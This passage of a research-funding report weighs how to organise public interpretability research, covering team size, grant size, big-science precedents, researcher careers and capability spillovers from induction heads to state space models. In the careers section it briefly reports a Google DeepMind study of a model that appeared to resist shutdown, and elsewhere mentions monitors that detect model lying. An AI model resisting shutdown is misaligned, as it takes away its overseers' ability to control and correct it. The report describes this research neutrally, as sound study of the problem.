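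The main finding is now in serious doubt, because the score depends on how many references a paper has. Suppose the paper on reading activations had also cited a textbook that 95 other papers cite. Those papers would count as "old only" even though they have nothing to do with the new method, and the score would fall from 0.4 to 2 / 100, or 0.02. Larger teams tend to cite more references, which lowers their scores.

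*The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) tested this with the journal *PNAS*, which published some articles in a longer, online-only format between 2011 and 2015. The longer articles had 39% more references but were otherwise similar, and their disruption scores were closer to zero. In a separate analysis of 7.8 million papers, adjusting for references and citations left a tiny effect in the opposite direction, with teams of 25 scoring 0.09 standard deviations higher than teams of two.

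Lingfei Wu, one of the three researchers behind the original finding, replied to the critics with two other colleagues in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025). They say the critics counted citations for only five years, and argue that papers by small teams often take a decade or more to attract attention. When they applied the critics' model to older papers, small teams again scored higher on disruption once the papers had had at least ten years to collect citations.

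That defense has looked weaker since October 2026. In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until every team size had about the same mix of long and short reference lists. Disruption scores then rose with team size, whether they counted citations over two years or 30. They also proposed a new score, which compares a paper with each of its references separately and averages the results. This score rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. It ranked papers that had won Nobel Prizes or similar recognition above ordinary papers at least 94% of the time, while the old score did so between 26% and 79% of the time, depending on the prize.

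However, the new score probably rewards fame as well as originality. Suppose 1,000 later papers cite a work, 100 of them also cite its one reference, and another 100 cite only the reference. The score is (900 − 100) / 1,100, or 0.73. If only ten papers cite the work, one of them also cites the reference, and 100 others still cite only the reference, the score is 8 / 110, or 0.07, even though 90% of the papers citing the work leave out the reference in both cases. Prize-winning papers usually have many citations, so they would score well even if they hadn't displaced any earlier work. Huang and Xie don't claim that adding authors makes a paper more disruptive.

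A funder therefore has no good reason to expect either small or large interpretability teams to be more original. The number of authors on a paper is also weak evidence of how a funder organized the work, since a team of two can use a central facility such as NDIF, and an open grant program can pay for a team of 30.

### A few large grants or many small ones?

The evidence on grant size is more consistent. *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) screened 3,567 articles and reviewed 92 in detail. Nineteen of these measured how grant size related to scientific performance, usually by counting papers or citations. In 17 of them, larger grants brought worse results, made no difference, or brought diminishing gains above a certain size. The other two reported benefits from larger grants but didn't check whether the gains leveled off.

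The funding level at which extra money stops helping much varies widely. One analysis of 2,938 grants from the US National Institute of General Medical Sciences found only modest gains in output once a laboratory had about $250,000–300,000, and a decline above about $750,000. At the National Institute of Mental Health, returns on basic research began to diminish only above about $4.5 million per grant.

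Extra money still produces research when returns diminish. If a laboratory publishes six papers with $300,000 and nine with $600,000, the second $300,000 produces three papers. The argument for spreading the money is that another laboratory might have produced six with it. This assumes that the next laboratory in line for funding is about as good, and a study of American heart and lung research suggests that it often is. In 2009, economic stimulus money paid for 165 projects that had missed the usual cutoff. Per million dollars, they had about the same citation impact as 458 projects funded in the normal way.

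Spreading money too thinly also seems to be a mistake. Aagaard and colleagues conclude that very small grants look as unfavorable as very large ones, and several studies in their review support groups of about five to eight people. An interpretability grant is too small if the team can neither buy nor get access to a machine that can hold the model it wants to study. A shared platform lowers that minimum, so a funder that pays for one can give smaller grants.

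Nearly half of the 92 articles are about medical research, and more than half are about the United States or Canada. Counting papers also undervalues shared tools. Gemma Scope would count as one publication, though anyone can use its autoencoders. The review therefore gives a good reason to avoid very large grants for ordinary research projects, but provides little evidence about whether to fund one expensive resource that everyone shares.

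### The Human Brain Project

In 2013 the European Commission began funding the Human Brain Project, a ten-year effort with a promised budget of €1 billion. Its founder, Henry Markram of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, said it would simulate a human brain down to the level of cells within a decade. Many neuroscientists doubted that anyone knew enough to do this. The plan was to build the simulation up from detailed data about cells and molecules, while other researchers preferred to start from behavior and thought and work down.

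Markram and two other scientists formed the Human Brain Project's executive committee. In 2014 they cut most of the research on cognition from the plan for the next phase, and 18 laboratories left the project as a result. On July 7 more than 150 neuroscientists published the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014), in which they called the project too narrow and badly governed and asked for an independent review. If the review didn't lead to reform, they wanted the Commission to move the money to grants for individual investigators, and they pledged not to apply for the project's partner funding. The letter eventually gathered more than 800 signatures (Theil, 2015, *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong and How to Fix It*).

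A mediation committee of 27 members largely agreed with the critics in March 2015. Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015) reports that the committee objected to the concentration of power in a few leading scientists. It asked the project to divide the simulation into smaller, better-defined problems, bring back research on cognition, and open part of the budget to outside applicants. The project's board had already voted to replace its three-person committee with a larger one.

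The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 after receiving €607 million. It didn't simulate a human brain, but it produced a detailed brain atlas, models that surgeons are testing in a trial of epilepsy treatment, and EBRAINS, an online platform with data, software and computing for brain research. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* quotes Yves Frégnac, a member of the project, as saying, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." David Hansel, an outside neuroscientist, complained that the project never had a list of reasonable questions to answer.

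The Commission's final evaluation was much more favorable. Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024), in *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, credit the project with more than 3,000 publications and praise it for moving away from centralized decisions. They argue that smaller projects couldn't have brought so many disciplines together, and that the project's size allowed it to reorganize without starting again. But the Commission appointed the evaluators, who had also taken part in its earlier reviews of the project, and they didn't compare the project with other uses of the money. They report 8,475 returning users of EBRAINS but acknowledge that they didn't know exactly how many came from outside the project.

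The United States took a different approach at almost the same time. Its BRAIN Initiative focuses on tools for recording and mapping brain activity and pays many groups to develop them. According to Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014), the initiative had no single model at the center of its research. Zachary Mainen, who wrote the protest letter with Alexandre Pouget, drew the same contrast in Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott the Human Brain Project*. John Ngai, the initiative's director, defends collecting data without one grand goal when the steps towards it are uncertain.

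The American program is not a fair comparison for the European one because the US National Institutes of Health asked for $4.5 billion over 12 years, several times what the Human Brain Project received. The European project's troubles may also have had as much to do with its leaders as with its structure. Still, the structure made a scientific disagreement much more damaging. When the committee decided against research on cognition, the laboratories doing that research lost their place in Europe's largest brain project. Supporters of both approaches could have continued under a program of separate grants.

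Interpretability has the same weakness. Its researchers disagree about whether to study neurons or features, and "understand neural networks" is as vague a goal as "understand the brain". If Europe had founded an interpretability institute in 2024, it might well have put an enthusiast for sparse autoencoders in charge of the institute and its budget. Two years later, the researchers who wanted to study neurons would have had good reason to write a similar letter.

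EBRAINS was more successful because scientists with different theories could use it, much as researchers with different ideas use NDIF. But in March 2023 the Commission rejected a €38 million application to keep it running, and granted that sum, for work until 2026, only after reopening the competition.

### The Human Genome Project

Supporters of large brain projects often compared them to the Human Genome Project, which began in 1990 and published an essentially complete human DNA sequence in 2003. Nautilus' *The Big Problem with Big Science Ventures* questions that comparison because scientists understand so little about the brain. The genome project had a much clearer task, which was to determine the order of the about three billion chemical letters in a human genome. DNA has only four different letters, and the project's leaders wanted no more than one error in 10,000.

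The Human Genome Project centrally planned its target, quality standard and division of labor, but not the research that followed. Some biologists had objected beforehand that a government project would be too narrow and would stifle curiosity. Twenty centers in six countries took part, and five of them did most of the sequencing. A center responsible for part of a chromosome could choose its own equipment, and faster machines became available before the work was finished. The centers didn't have to agree on what any gene did, because a correct sequence would be useful regardless.

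At a meeting in Bermuda in 1996, the centers' leaders also agreed to put new stretches of sequence longer than about 1,000 letters online within 24 hours, without waiting to publish a paper. A laboratory looking for the cause of an inherited disease could therefore use the data years before the project ended.

A private company, Celera, began competing with the public project to sequence the human genome in 1998, which provided an unusual test of how much open release matters. Celera let academic scientists look at its sequence but restricted redistribution and charged companies for using it. In 2001 it had sequences for some genes that the public project hadn't sequenced yet. The public project had sequenced these genes by 2003, so Celera's restrictions on them lasted two years at most.

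In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), the economist Heidi Williams compared genes restricted by Celera with genes that had been public from the start. She also looked at how research on the same gene changed once its sequence became public. She measured research by the scientific papers linking a gene to a human trait or disease, and product development by whether anyone had developed a diagnostic test based on the gene. Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by about 20–30%, and the affected genes still hadn't caught up years afterwards.

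The public centers may have sequenced the most interesting genes first and left duller ones to Celera, which could bias the comparison. Williams adjusted for how much scientists had published about each gene beforehand, and the comparisons within a single gene are less affected by this problem. Patents don't seem to explain the result either. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), Bhaven Sampat and Williams found that patents on human genes had little effect on later research. Researchers were more likely held back by having to negotiate with Celera for access to the data.

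Open release is valuable in interpretability for the same reason it was in genome sequencing, which is that many researchers can build on the same resources, in this case activations, features or trained networks. If a company published a paper about its model's features but kept the feature collection private for two years, it might do lasting damage to outside research, even if it later released everything. But competition from Celera also helped by pushing the public project to speed up.

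The genome project's clear target is harder to reproduce in interpretability research. Two centers that sequence the same stretch of DNA can compare the letters and find out who made a mistake, but two interpretability teams may explain the same behavior differently and both pass their own tests. A central project modeled on the genome project would therefore suit only the parts of the field where outsiders can check whether the work is done, such as training a set of standard networks or saving checkpoints in a common format.

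### FlyWire

FlyWire, a more recent project, falls between the genome project and ordinary laboratory science. It produced the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain. Scientists at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia had already cut one fly's brain into about 7,000 slices and photographed them with an electron microscope. A team at Princeton University used AI to trace the neurons through the images and put the result online for others to correct.

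The software sometimes joined two neurons by mistake or cut off a branch. A researcher who studied vision might notice that a neuron from the eye seemed to end abruptly, follow it through the images and attach the missing piece. Everyone else then saw the corrected neuron. Researchers also added names and cell types for the parts of the brain they knew best, so the central team didn't need an expert on every region.

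*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald and colleagues, 2024) describes the finished map of 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. Correcting it took many people an estimated 33 years of combined labor. In a companion paper, *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, Schlegel and colleagues (2024) sorted the neurons into more than 8,400 types. The wider consortium had 287 researchers in 76 laboratories. The BRAIN Initiative, which helped pay for the work, had no central model of the brain but still supported a large, coordinated project once the task was well defined.

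Central organization helped FlyWire because everyone worked on the same images, and once one laboratory made a correction, the others didn't have to repeat it. Interpretability researchers could organize work on an open-weight model the same way. On a site like Neuronpedia, a group that studies medical language could correct the labels on medical features, while another group corrected the labels on features related to computer code.

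The map would need parts that stay the same, though. Two fly researchers can point to the same neuron even if they disagree about its purpose. Sparse autoencoders don't reliably provide such parts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained large autoencoders on part of Llama 3 8B from different random starting points, and only about 30% of the features matched. If the host of a shared map retrained its autoencoder, most of the volunteers' labels might no longer apply. A released model's neurons never change, so their labels would last, even if neurons aren't the best unit for explaining the model. The host could also keep one autoencoder fixed and accept that later methods would need a new map.

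### Should large projects grow from the bottom up?

Some AI safety researchers argue that large-scale science in their field should grow out of smaller collaborations instead of starting with a government plan. They distinguish top-down projects, in which a government sets the goal, from bottom-up ones, in which scientists pool resources because no group can afford the equipment alone, as physicists do at CERN. They fear that a top-down program would choose a narrow goal too early and miss unforeseen dangers. They also doubt that competing AI companies could agree on a goal that served everyone.

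A bottom-up effort might begin with one company claim about a model, such as that a monitor will detect when the model lies. An interpretability group could test the monitor's use of activations, statisticians could work out how many test cases it needs, and government staff could explain what evidence they would accept. If several such groups needed the same models and software, they could then ask for a shared facility. By then they would know what it should contain and how to work together.

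The Human Brain Project supports this argument, since its leaders set the goal before the field had agreed on it. The Human Genome Project is a counterexample, because government agencies planned it from early on over the objections of many biologists. FlyWire shows that even work by scattered volunteers may need a central investment first, because nobody could have corrected the map before Janelia had made the images and Princeton had built the software.

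Bottom-up growth may also be too slow. Supporters of the idea admit that universities are unlikely to organize themselves across disciplines soon, and that big science is more likely to begin with a government program. They see the UK AI Security Institute as a sign that a government body can have a clear purpose and still leave room for basic research. A funder could still use part of the bottom-up approach by paying for small collaborations now and building a shared facility only for needs that several of them have in common.

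### How far do the comparisons go?

Three projects are too few to support a general rule. People who write about large-scale science keep citing the same famous successes and failures, which they choose already knowing the outcomes. Nobody knows how many sensible, well-run central projects achieved little and attracted no attention. The three projects also differed in budget, leadership and subject, so comparing them can suggest why central organization helped or hurt but can't isolate its effect.

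None of these projects studied a commercial product that kept changing, either. The human genome was essentially the same in 2003 as in 1990. The images of the fly's brain appeared in 2018 and were still worth mapping six years later. By contrast, a map of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, would now describe a model far behind the ones people use. Celera competed to read the genome but didn't own it, whereas AI companies own their models and replace them every few months.

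Unlike with brains, researchers can copy neural networks exactly and record every activation without damaging anything, so they can repeat much of a mapping project automatically when a new model appears. A public project could plan for this by spending less on checking one model by hand and more on software that can map the next.

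## Where do interpretability researchers work, and what moves them?

Any public program would have to hire from a small group. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in July 2025 that the field had only recently grown to "a couple of hundred people". Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that more than 600 people attended a workshop later that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but many of them probably work mainly on other things. A new institute that wanted 50 experienced researchers would have to hire a sizable share of them from existing teams.

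### Counting the researchers

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists organizations that work on technical AI safety, with a rough estimate of each one's staff. The ten it labels as interpretability groups have an estimated total of 122 full-time positions, including 40 at Anthropic and 29 at Goodfire. The author found organizations partly with an AI search tool and estimated their staff from their websites. The total leaves out Google DeepMind's interpretability team because the list puts all of that company's safety staff in a general category. It also includes only two university groups. One academic commented that the list misses many university researchers who work on safety without belonging to a safety organization.

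The author list of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, the survey published in January 2025, gives a very different picture.

| Employer | The survey's 29 authors | Estimated staff of the ten groups |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7 (24%) | 78 (64%) |
| Universities | 9 (31%) | 17 (14%) |
| Nonprofits and independent groups | 13 (45%) | 27 (22%) |
| Government | 0 | 0 |

The survey's authors aren't a representative sample of interpretability researchers. Apollo Research organized the survey for Schmidt Sciences and supplied six of them, about a third of its estimated staff of 19. Anthropic supplied three, less than a tenth of its 40. Without Apollo, companies and nonprofits would have seven authors each and universities nine. The survey also covers only the mechanistic branch of the field, and none of its authors listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Meta or a Chinese institution.

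Affiliations also go out of date. Jeff Wu is listed under Anthropic but did the work before joining the company. The journal version of September 2025 listed the lead author, Lee Sharkey, under Apollo, but a few months later *The Cognitive Revolution*'s podcast episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* introduced Sharkey as being at Goodfire. Counting Sharkey there would give companies eight authors and nonprofits 12. Both moves were to companies, but two people are too few to show a trend, and other authors may have moved too.

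Companies probably employ more full-time interpretability researchers than universities or nonprofits do, while universities probably have more people who study it part-time or as students. Governments probably employ few. The staff list includes 50 people at the UK AI Security Institute, but they are listed under evaluations, and only some of them are likely to study internals.

### From universities to companies

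Much better figures exist for AI researchers in general. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked scientific papers to US employment records for 42,000 AI researchers. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) used online career profiles to follow 150,000 people worldwide who had published at computer science conferences.

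| Measure | Among whom | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in industry | US AI researchers | 48% (2001) | 68% (2019) |
| Leave universities in a given year | US academic AI researchers under 40 | 4.4% (2010) | 6.6% (2021) |
| Work in academia three years after a PhD | Published computer scientists | 61% (2005) | 47% (2020) |
| Work at one of six large technology companies after a PhD | Published computer scientists | 5% (2005) | 11% (2020) |

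If a university department had 20 AI researchers under 40 and replaced nobody who left, it would lose about four of them in five years at the 2010 departure rate and about six at the 2021 rate. Some would come back, since only about 70% of those who left universities stayed in industry over the next five years.

Akcigit and colleagues count everyone who works outside a university as working in industry, so a researcher who left a university for a nonprofit like EleutherAI would count as a loss to industry. The six companies in the other study are Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft. That list includes Google DeepMind's parent company but leaves out Anthropic, OpenAI and Goodfire, which matter a great deal in interpretability.

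Researchers who move to industry tend to be young and highly cited. Briefly's *Why sky-high pay for AI researchers is bad for the future* describes a model, based on nearly seven million papers, in which young scholars with highly cited work were 100 times more likely to move to industry within a year than ten-year veterans with average citations. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) cites an earlier finding that a quarter of AI researchers at five leading institutions move to industry. That figure is a share of an elite group, so it can't be compared with the yearly rates in the table.

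Publishing a paper at a leading conference makes a researcher more likely to move to a company. Miserocchi and colleagues studied about 18,000 researchers who first submitted a paper to the conference ICLR between 2017 and 2020. They compared authors whose papers were accepted with similar authors whose papers received similar reviews but were rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six companies by about 3 percentage points after a year, and by 4.5–6.7 points over the following two years. The effect was largest for students and postdocs. A public grant that helps a student publish at a leading conference therefore also helps companies find that student.

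None of these studies measures interpretability researchers separately. These researchers might leave universities more often than others because companies have the closed models, or less often because many care about safety and can work at nonprofits.

### Reasons to move

Pay is the best-documented reason researchers move to industry. Akcigit and colleagues found that from 2011 to 2021, men in AI research earned an average of $158,000 a year in industry and $93,000 at universities, while women earned $113,000 and $77,000 (in 2015 dollars). The university averages include some doctoral students, which exaggerates the gap. AI researchers who left for industry earned 63% more than similar ones who moved between universities, compared with 23% more for scientists in all fields.

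The gap is much larger at the top. In 2021 it took about $1.9 million a year to be among the best-paid 1% of AI researchers in industry, compared with $392,000 at universities. Reported offers since then have reached $250 million over four years. Few interpretability researchers are likely to receive anything like that, so a public employer that wants to keep them has to compete with ordinary company salaries.

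Access to models probably matters more in interpretability than in most of AI, because outsiders rarely get to experiment on the internals of closed models, and academics often lack the computing power to study even open-weight ones. But some useful work needs neither. Nanda told Wiblin about a Google DeepMind project on a model that seemed to resist being shut down. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about whether finishing its task came first. When they told it that allowing the shutdown was more important, the resistance disappeared. Nanda said that anyone could do this kind of research on a good open-weight model. Because the project didn't require internal access, it is little evidence of how far outsiders can get with methods that do, such as activation patching.

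A researcher who joins a company may have to give up publishing. Three years after leaving a university for a company, AI researchers published 64% fewer papers than those who had moved between universities, and filed over six times as many successful patents as expected from their earlier record. These figures don't separate cases where a company refused permission to publish from cases where the researcher had other work to do. At five AI conferences, the share of papers with an industry author has fallen since its peak in 2018–2021, according to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026). Interpretability teams may be less secretive than average, since Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published many of their methods.

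Universities offer tenure to some professors, but most younger researchers depend on grants. Allen and Taufer report that the NSF's total funding held steady in fiscal year 2025, but that it made about 20% fewer new grants and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%. A postdoc whose supervisor has lost a grant may take a company job even if the pay is no better.

Visa rules sometimes favor public employers. More than half of the AI researchers in US industry between 2011 and 2021 were born abroad. US law exempts universities and nonprofit research organizations from the annual cap on H-1B work visas, while most companies must enter a lottery. A public program loses part of this advantage if it restricts who can lead a project, as AI Forge does.

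The employment data don't record why anyone moved, so nobody can rank these reasons with much confidence. A public funder has the least control over company salaries. It could do more about job security by offering five-year contracts, and about access by negotiating with companies on behalf of many researchers.

### Training programs and where they lead

A doctorate is the traditional way into the field, but mentorship programs are much faster. The best known is MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors for 10 to 12 weeks. MATS says interpretability featured in 52% of the presentations by its winter 2023–24 group. Admission is now competitive, with about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers for summer 2026.

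MATS reported in its call for that summer's program that it had trained 446 people over four years. About 80% of its alumni worked in AI safety or security, and about 10% had co-founded a start-up in the field. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay found a similar share, 80%, in the profiles of 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS. Most of those in AI safety worked at nonprofits. About 30 people, or 4.5%, worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. Clay worked quickly, judged by eye who counted as working in AI safety, and included only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn.

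The 80% figure also covers very different situations. MATS followed up with 36 people who had continued their research in a spring 2024 extension of its winter program. Within five months, 33% were doing independent research, 22% were pursuing a PhD, 17% had no job and only 6% worked at technical safety organizations. Independent research often means living on short grants, so some of these people would probably have welcomed a longer public contract.

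A later MATS alumni survey, which received 123 responses in 2025, is hard to use. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer, and the share working at AI safety organizations is 50–80% or more in the summary but 83–100% for every group in the table. Respondents most often credited the program with improving their research skills, followed closely by strengthening their résumés.

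Companies run training programs too. Anthropic reports that over 35% of past fellows in its four-month program joined the company full-time to work on safety, so the fellowship is also a way for the company to try out future employees. The weekly pay reported in Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* comes to about $16,700 a month. For autumn 2026, MATS offered $5,000 a month plus housing and meals. Applicants to Anthropic's program need their own permission to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, because Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for fellows.

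### What each form of organization does to careers

A professor visiting a CERN-style facility could spend six months running experiments on a closed model without resigning, then return to teach students what they had learned. The facility would provide access to the model, while the home institution would continue to provide pay and job security. This arrangement works badly for people without a permanent post, including many independent researchers, unless the facility also pays them. The facility's own engineers would need permanent jobs, since visitors can't keep the machines running.

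The fixed terms in a DARPA-style program affect far fewer people, because one manager may direct a dozen teams. A researcher who would never join the civil service for life might join for three years. But a manager who expects to work for an AI company afterwards has a reason not to upset it, so the agency should keep managers out of decisions that affect companies they are negotiating jobs with.

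A researcher on a one-year award from such a program has to start looking for the next job after about nine months, which is also when the project needs the most work. Universities can help by promising a second year from their own funds, but only rich ones can do this often. One-year awards suit company staff on leave and professors much better than postdocs who have to move to another city.

When a focused research organization ends, all its staff lose their jobs at the same time. Suppose it has 20 staff and hands its software to a permanent foundation that can afford five. The other 15 will have spent years learning to run very large models, a skill that AI companies pay well for. Many would probably join one of those companies, and the best might leave a year early. The funder could reduce early departures by paying a bonus for staying until the handover, or by starting another project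 that needs the same engineers.

Open grants train the most new people, but a three-year grant doesn't cover a five-year doctorate, so a professor usually needs at least two grants to support one student. If ten students follow the pattern for published computer scientists in 2020, then three years after graduating about five will work in academia, one will work at one of the six large companies, and the rest will be at other companies, nonprofits or elsewhere. A funder that wants more people who can inspect AI systems shouldn't see the departures from academia as a failure, though one that wants to build up university research might.

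### When a researcher joins a company

Suppose a university researcher develops a better way to detect lies from activations and then joins Anthropic. The company could test the method on its newest model within weeks, which the researcher couldn't have done at the university. The university would lose the person best able to improve the method and teach it to students. If the researcher published the method and code before leaving, other groups could continue the work, but they wouldn't know whether the method worked on the closed model unless Anthropic told them.

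Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that, across computer science, researchers who joined the six large companies published 57% fewer papers over five years than those who took tenure-track jobs, and 46% fewer in AI. They calculate that the public loses about 1,050 AI papers a year as a result. They warn that the estimate could be too high, because some researchers may have published unusually many papers just before moving, to attract an offer.

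Quality is harder to judge. The same study found that people who joined the companies produced more AI papers in the top tenth by citations, while *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* reports that researchers' work tends to become less novel and less influential after they move. Both studies cover only work that companies make public, so they may miss contributions such as a method that helps a company find a flaw before release.

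Companies do release some of their work to the public. Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the survey, helped build the Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders, which few universities could have afforded to train. Moves to companies therefore do the least harm when the company keeps releasing tools and the public team has enough staff left to continue. The most harm occurs when a small group loses the only person who can maintain its software.

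Some people also leave safety research. A 2024 review by MATS mentions an alumnus on Anthropic's pretraining team, which does the first and largest stage of training a new model. That person may still use what they learned about interpretability, but the aim would be to make models more capable as well as safer.

### Has any program kept its researchers?

None of the programs described here has shown that it keeps people in public interpretability research. The MATS figure of 80% includes people on company safety teams as well as those at nonprofits and universities, and it includes people who have switched from interpretability to other safety research. It also doesn't measure what these people would have done without MATS. Anyone who wins one of 120 places from 2,200 applications probably had good prospects already. The Howard Hughes study found that long, secure funding was associated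 with more highly cited papers, but it didn't test whether scientists were less likely to leave.

MATS could find out more by comparing applicants who just won a place with those who just missed one, much as Miserocchi and colleagues did with conference papers. It would need to record whether each applicant still studied interpretability two years later and who employed them. With 100 people on each side of the cutoff, a difference of less than about 14 percentage points could easily be due to chance, so MATS would have to combine several years of applicants.

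A funder could test more directly whether job security keeps people in public research. With 200 suitable researchers and enough money, it could give five-year contracts to half of them, chosen by lot, and the usual shorter contracts to the rest, then compare how many in each group were still doing public research after three years. If the longer contracts made no difference, the funder would do better to plan for people to leave, by training more researchers and making sure that at least two people on each team understood every important tool.

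## How should results be released if they can also make AI more capable?

Most interpretability researchers publish their papers and code, so AI companies can use their ideas without hiring them. If those ideas help a company build more capable AI, the gain is a capability spillover. This worries people who support the research for the sake of safety, because public money could speed up the development of the systems they consider dangerous. People who want AI to progress faster would see the spillover as a benefit.

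Understanding how networks work can make AI more capable in four main ways. An explanation of how today's networks do something can suggest a better architecture, the arrangement of parts engineers choose before training. Readings of a model's activations can guide its training. Tools that show what a model has learned can help engineers find out sooner why a training run went wrong. Engineers who know which computations a model needs can leave out unneeded ones, so the model takes less compute to run.

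### From induction heads to H3

The best-known case involves attention, the mechanism that lets a language model use information from earlier text. In a Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, attention compares each token with every token before it, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Each attention layer contains several "heads" that respond to different patterns in the text.

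In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, which continue sequences that have appeared before. If "Professor Okafor" appears in a text and "Professor" appears again later, an induction head finds the first "Professor" and copies the word that followed it. The researchers argued that this copying accounts for most of a model's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt.

Later that year Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used the idea to work out why state space models, a cheaper alternative to attention, were worse at language. A state space model doesn't look back. It carries forward a list of numbers of fixed length, called the state, and updates it at every token:

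new state = A × old state + B × new input

Training determines A, which controls what the model keeps, and B, which controls what it adds. Anything the model will need later has to fit into the state.

Fu and colleagues tested several designs on two artificial tasks. In associative recall, the model reads pairs of letters and numbers, such as

a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a

and has to answer "2", because 2 followed "a" the first time. The induction-head task is similar but has only one marker to remember, in a longer sequence. The first two columns below give the share of correct answers from small two-layer models. The last two give results on ordinary text for models with about 125 million weights. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

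| Design | Induction-head task | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% | – | – |
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | – |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention (Transformer) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.6 | – |

Fu and colleagues concluded that two existing state space designs, S4D and Gated State Spaces, could not remember what came after a particular token or compare tokens that are far apart. They designed a new layer, H3, to do both. When H3 processes the "2" in the example, one part of its state still holds the previous token, "a". Because that "a" is present, a multiplication stores the 2 in a second, longer-lasting part of the state. When "a" appears again, another multiplication outputs the 2.

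H3 closed most of the gap with the Transformer on real text, and a hybrid that kept two attention layers did better than the Transformer. But most of the hybrid's advantage came from mixing the two kinds of layer, so interpretability deserves less credit for it than it may seem. Gated State Spaces had nearly failed the induction-head task, yet with two attention layers it reached 19.8 in the same table, only 0.2 worse than the H3 hybrid.

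Fu and colleagues credit the Anthropic research for the choice of tasks, but the study of associative recall is much older. *Zoology* (2023), a later paper on the same ability, cites studies of it from as early as 1969 and tests of neural networks on artificial versions from 2014. Interpretability research added a reason to believe that associative recall mattered for language.

*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) took the approach further. To choose between designs before training larger models, it used test tasks "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability" and made them harder, for example by enlarging the vocabulary. The resulting architecture, Hyena, used no attention. At 335 million weights, it matched a Transformer's perplexity with 20% less training compute. On sequences of 64,000 tokens, a Hyena layer ran 100 times faster than a highly optimized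 attention layer, though a whole model has other parts that wouldn't speed up.

### What became of these designs?

Descendants of H3 and Hyena are now used in some very large models, although neither architecture replaced the Transformer. For a while it was reasonable to expect both to fall out of use, as most clever architectures do when models get larger.

The first important descendant of H3 was *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023), whose second author, Tri Dao, had also co-led the work on H3. Mamba combined H3's design with a standard Transformer component and let the model keep or forget information depending on the current token. Gu and Dao say artificial tasks, including the induction-head task, guided this change. Mamba could still solve that task on sequences of more than a million tokens, and a version with 3 billion weights matched Transformers twice its size on language.

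The chip company Nvidia then adopted an improved version, Mamba-2. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a family of language models with many Mamba-2 layers and only a few attention layers. While a model writes, each attention layer must store information about every earlier token, whereas a Mamba-2 layer's state stays the same size. If engineers replaced 40 of a model's 50 attention layers with Mamba-2 layers, the memory needed for each additional token would fall by 80%. This helps most with agents, whose sessions can be very long.

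*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that a 550-billion-weight model of this kind produces text five times as fast as other leading open models, with about the same accuracy. Nvidia made several other changes to the design, so nobody can say how much of the gain comes from Mamba-2, let alone from research on induction heads. But Nvidia has continued to use Mamba-2 layers, including in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026).

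Hyena's descendants have done well in biology. *Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale* (Ku, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes StripedHyena 2, which mixes several kinds of Hyena layer with some attention. At 40 billion weights, it trains 1.2 to 2.9 times as fast as an optimized Transformer. StripedHyena 2 is the basis of Evo 2, a family of models that process DNA sequences.

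Attention is still in use. *Priming* (2026) reports that pure state space models still do worse at recalling something from far back, the weakness Fu and colleagues set out to fix. According to *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), hybrids are becoming more common, but developers still use designs with attention alone.

A 550-billion-weight model can therefore be traced back to an interpretability result published about four years earlier. It is much harder to say whether AI would be less capable today if Anthropic had kept induction heads secret, because other researchers were already improving state space models and could have tried associative recall anyway. A reviewer in early 2022 would also have had little reason to expect that a description of how Transformers copy text would help people build a different kind of model.

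Secrecy would also have harmed the field considerably. Barez and colleagues use induction heads as a case study three times in their survey, to explain features, circuits and how abilities develop during training. The spillover also harms interpretability, because researchers built most of their tools for Transformers. Barez and colleagues list applying these tools to other architectures as an open problem.

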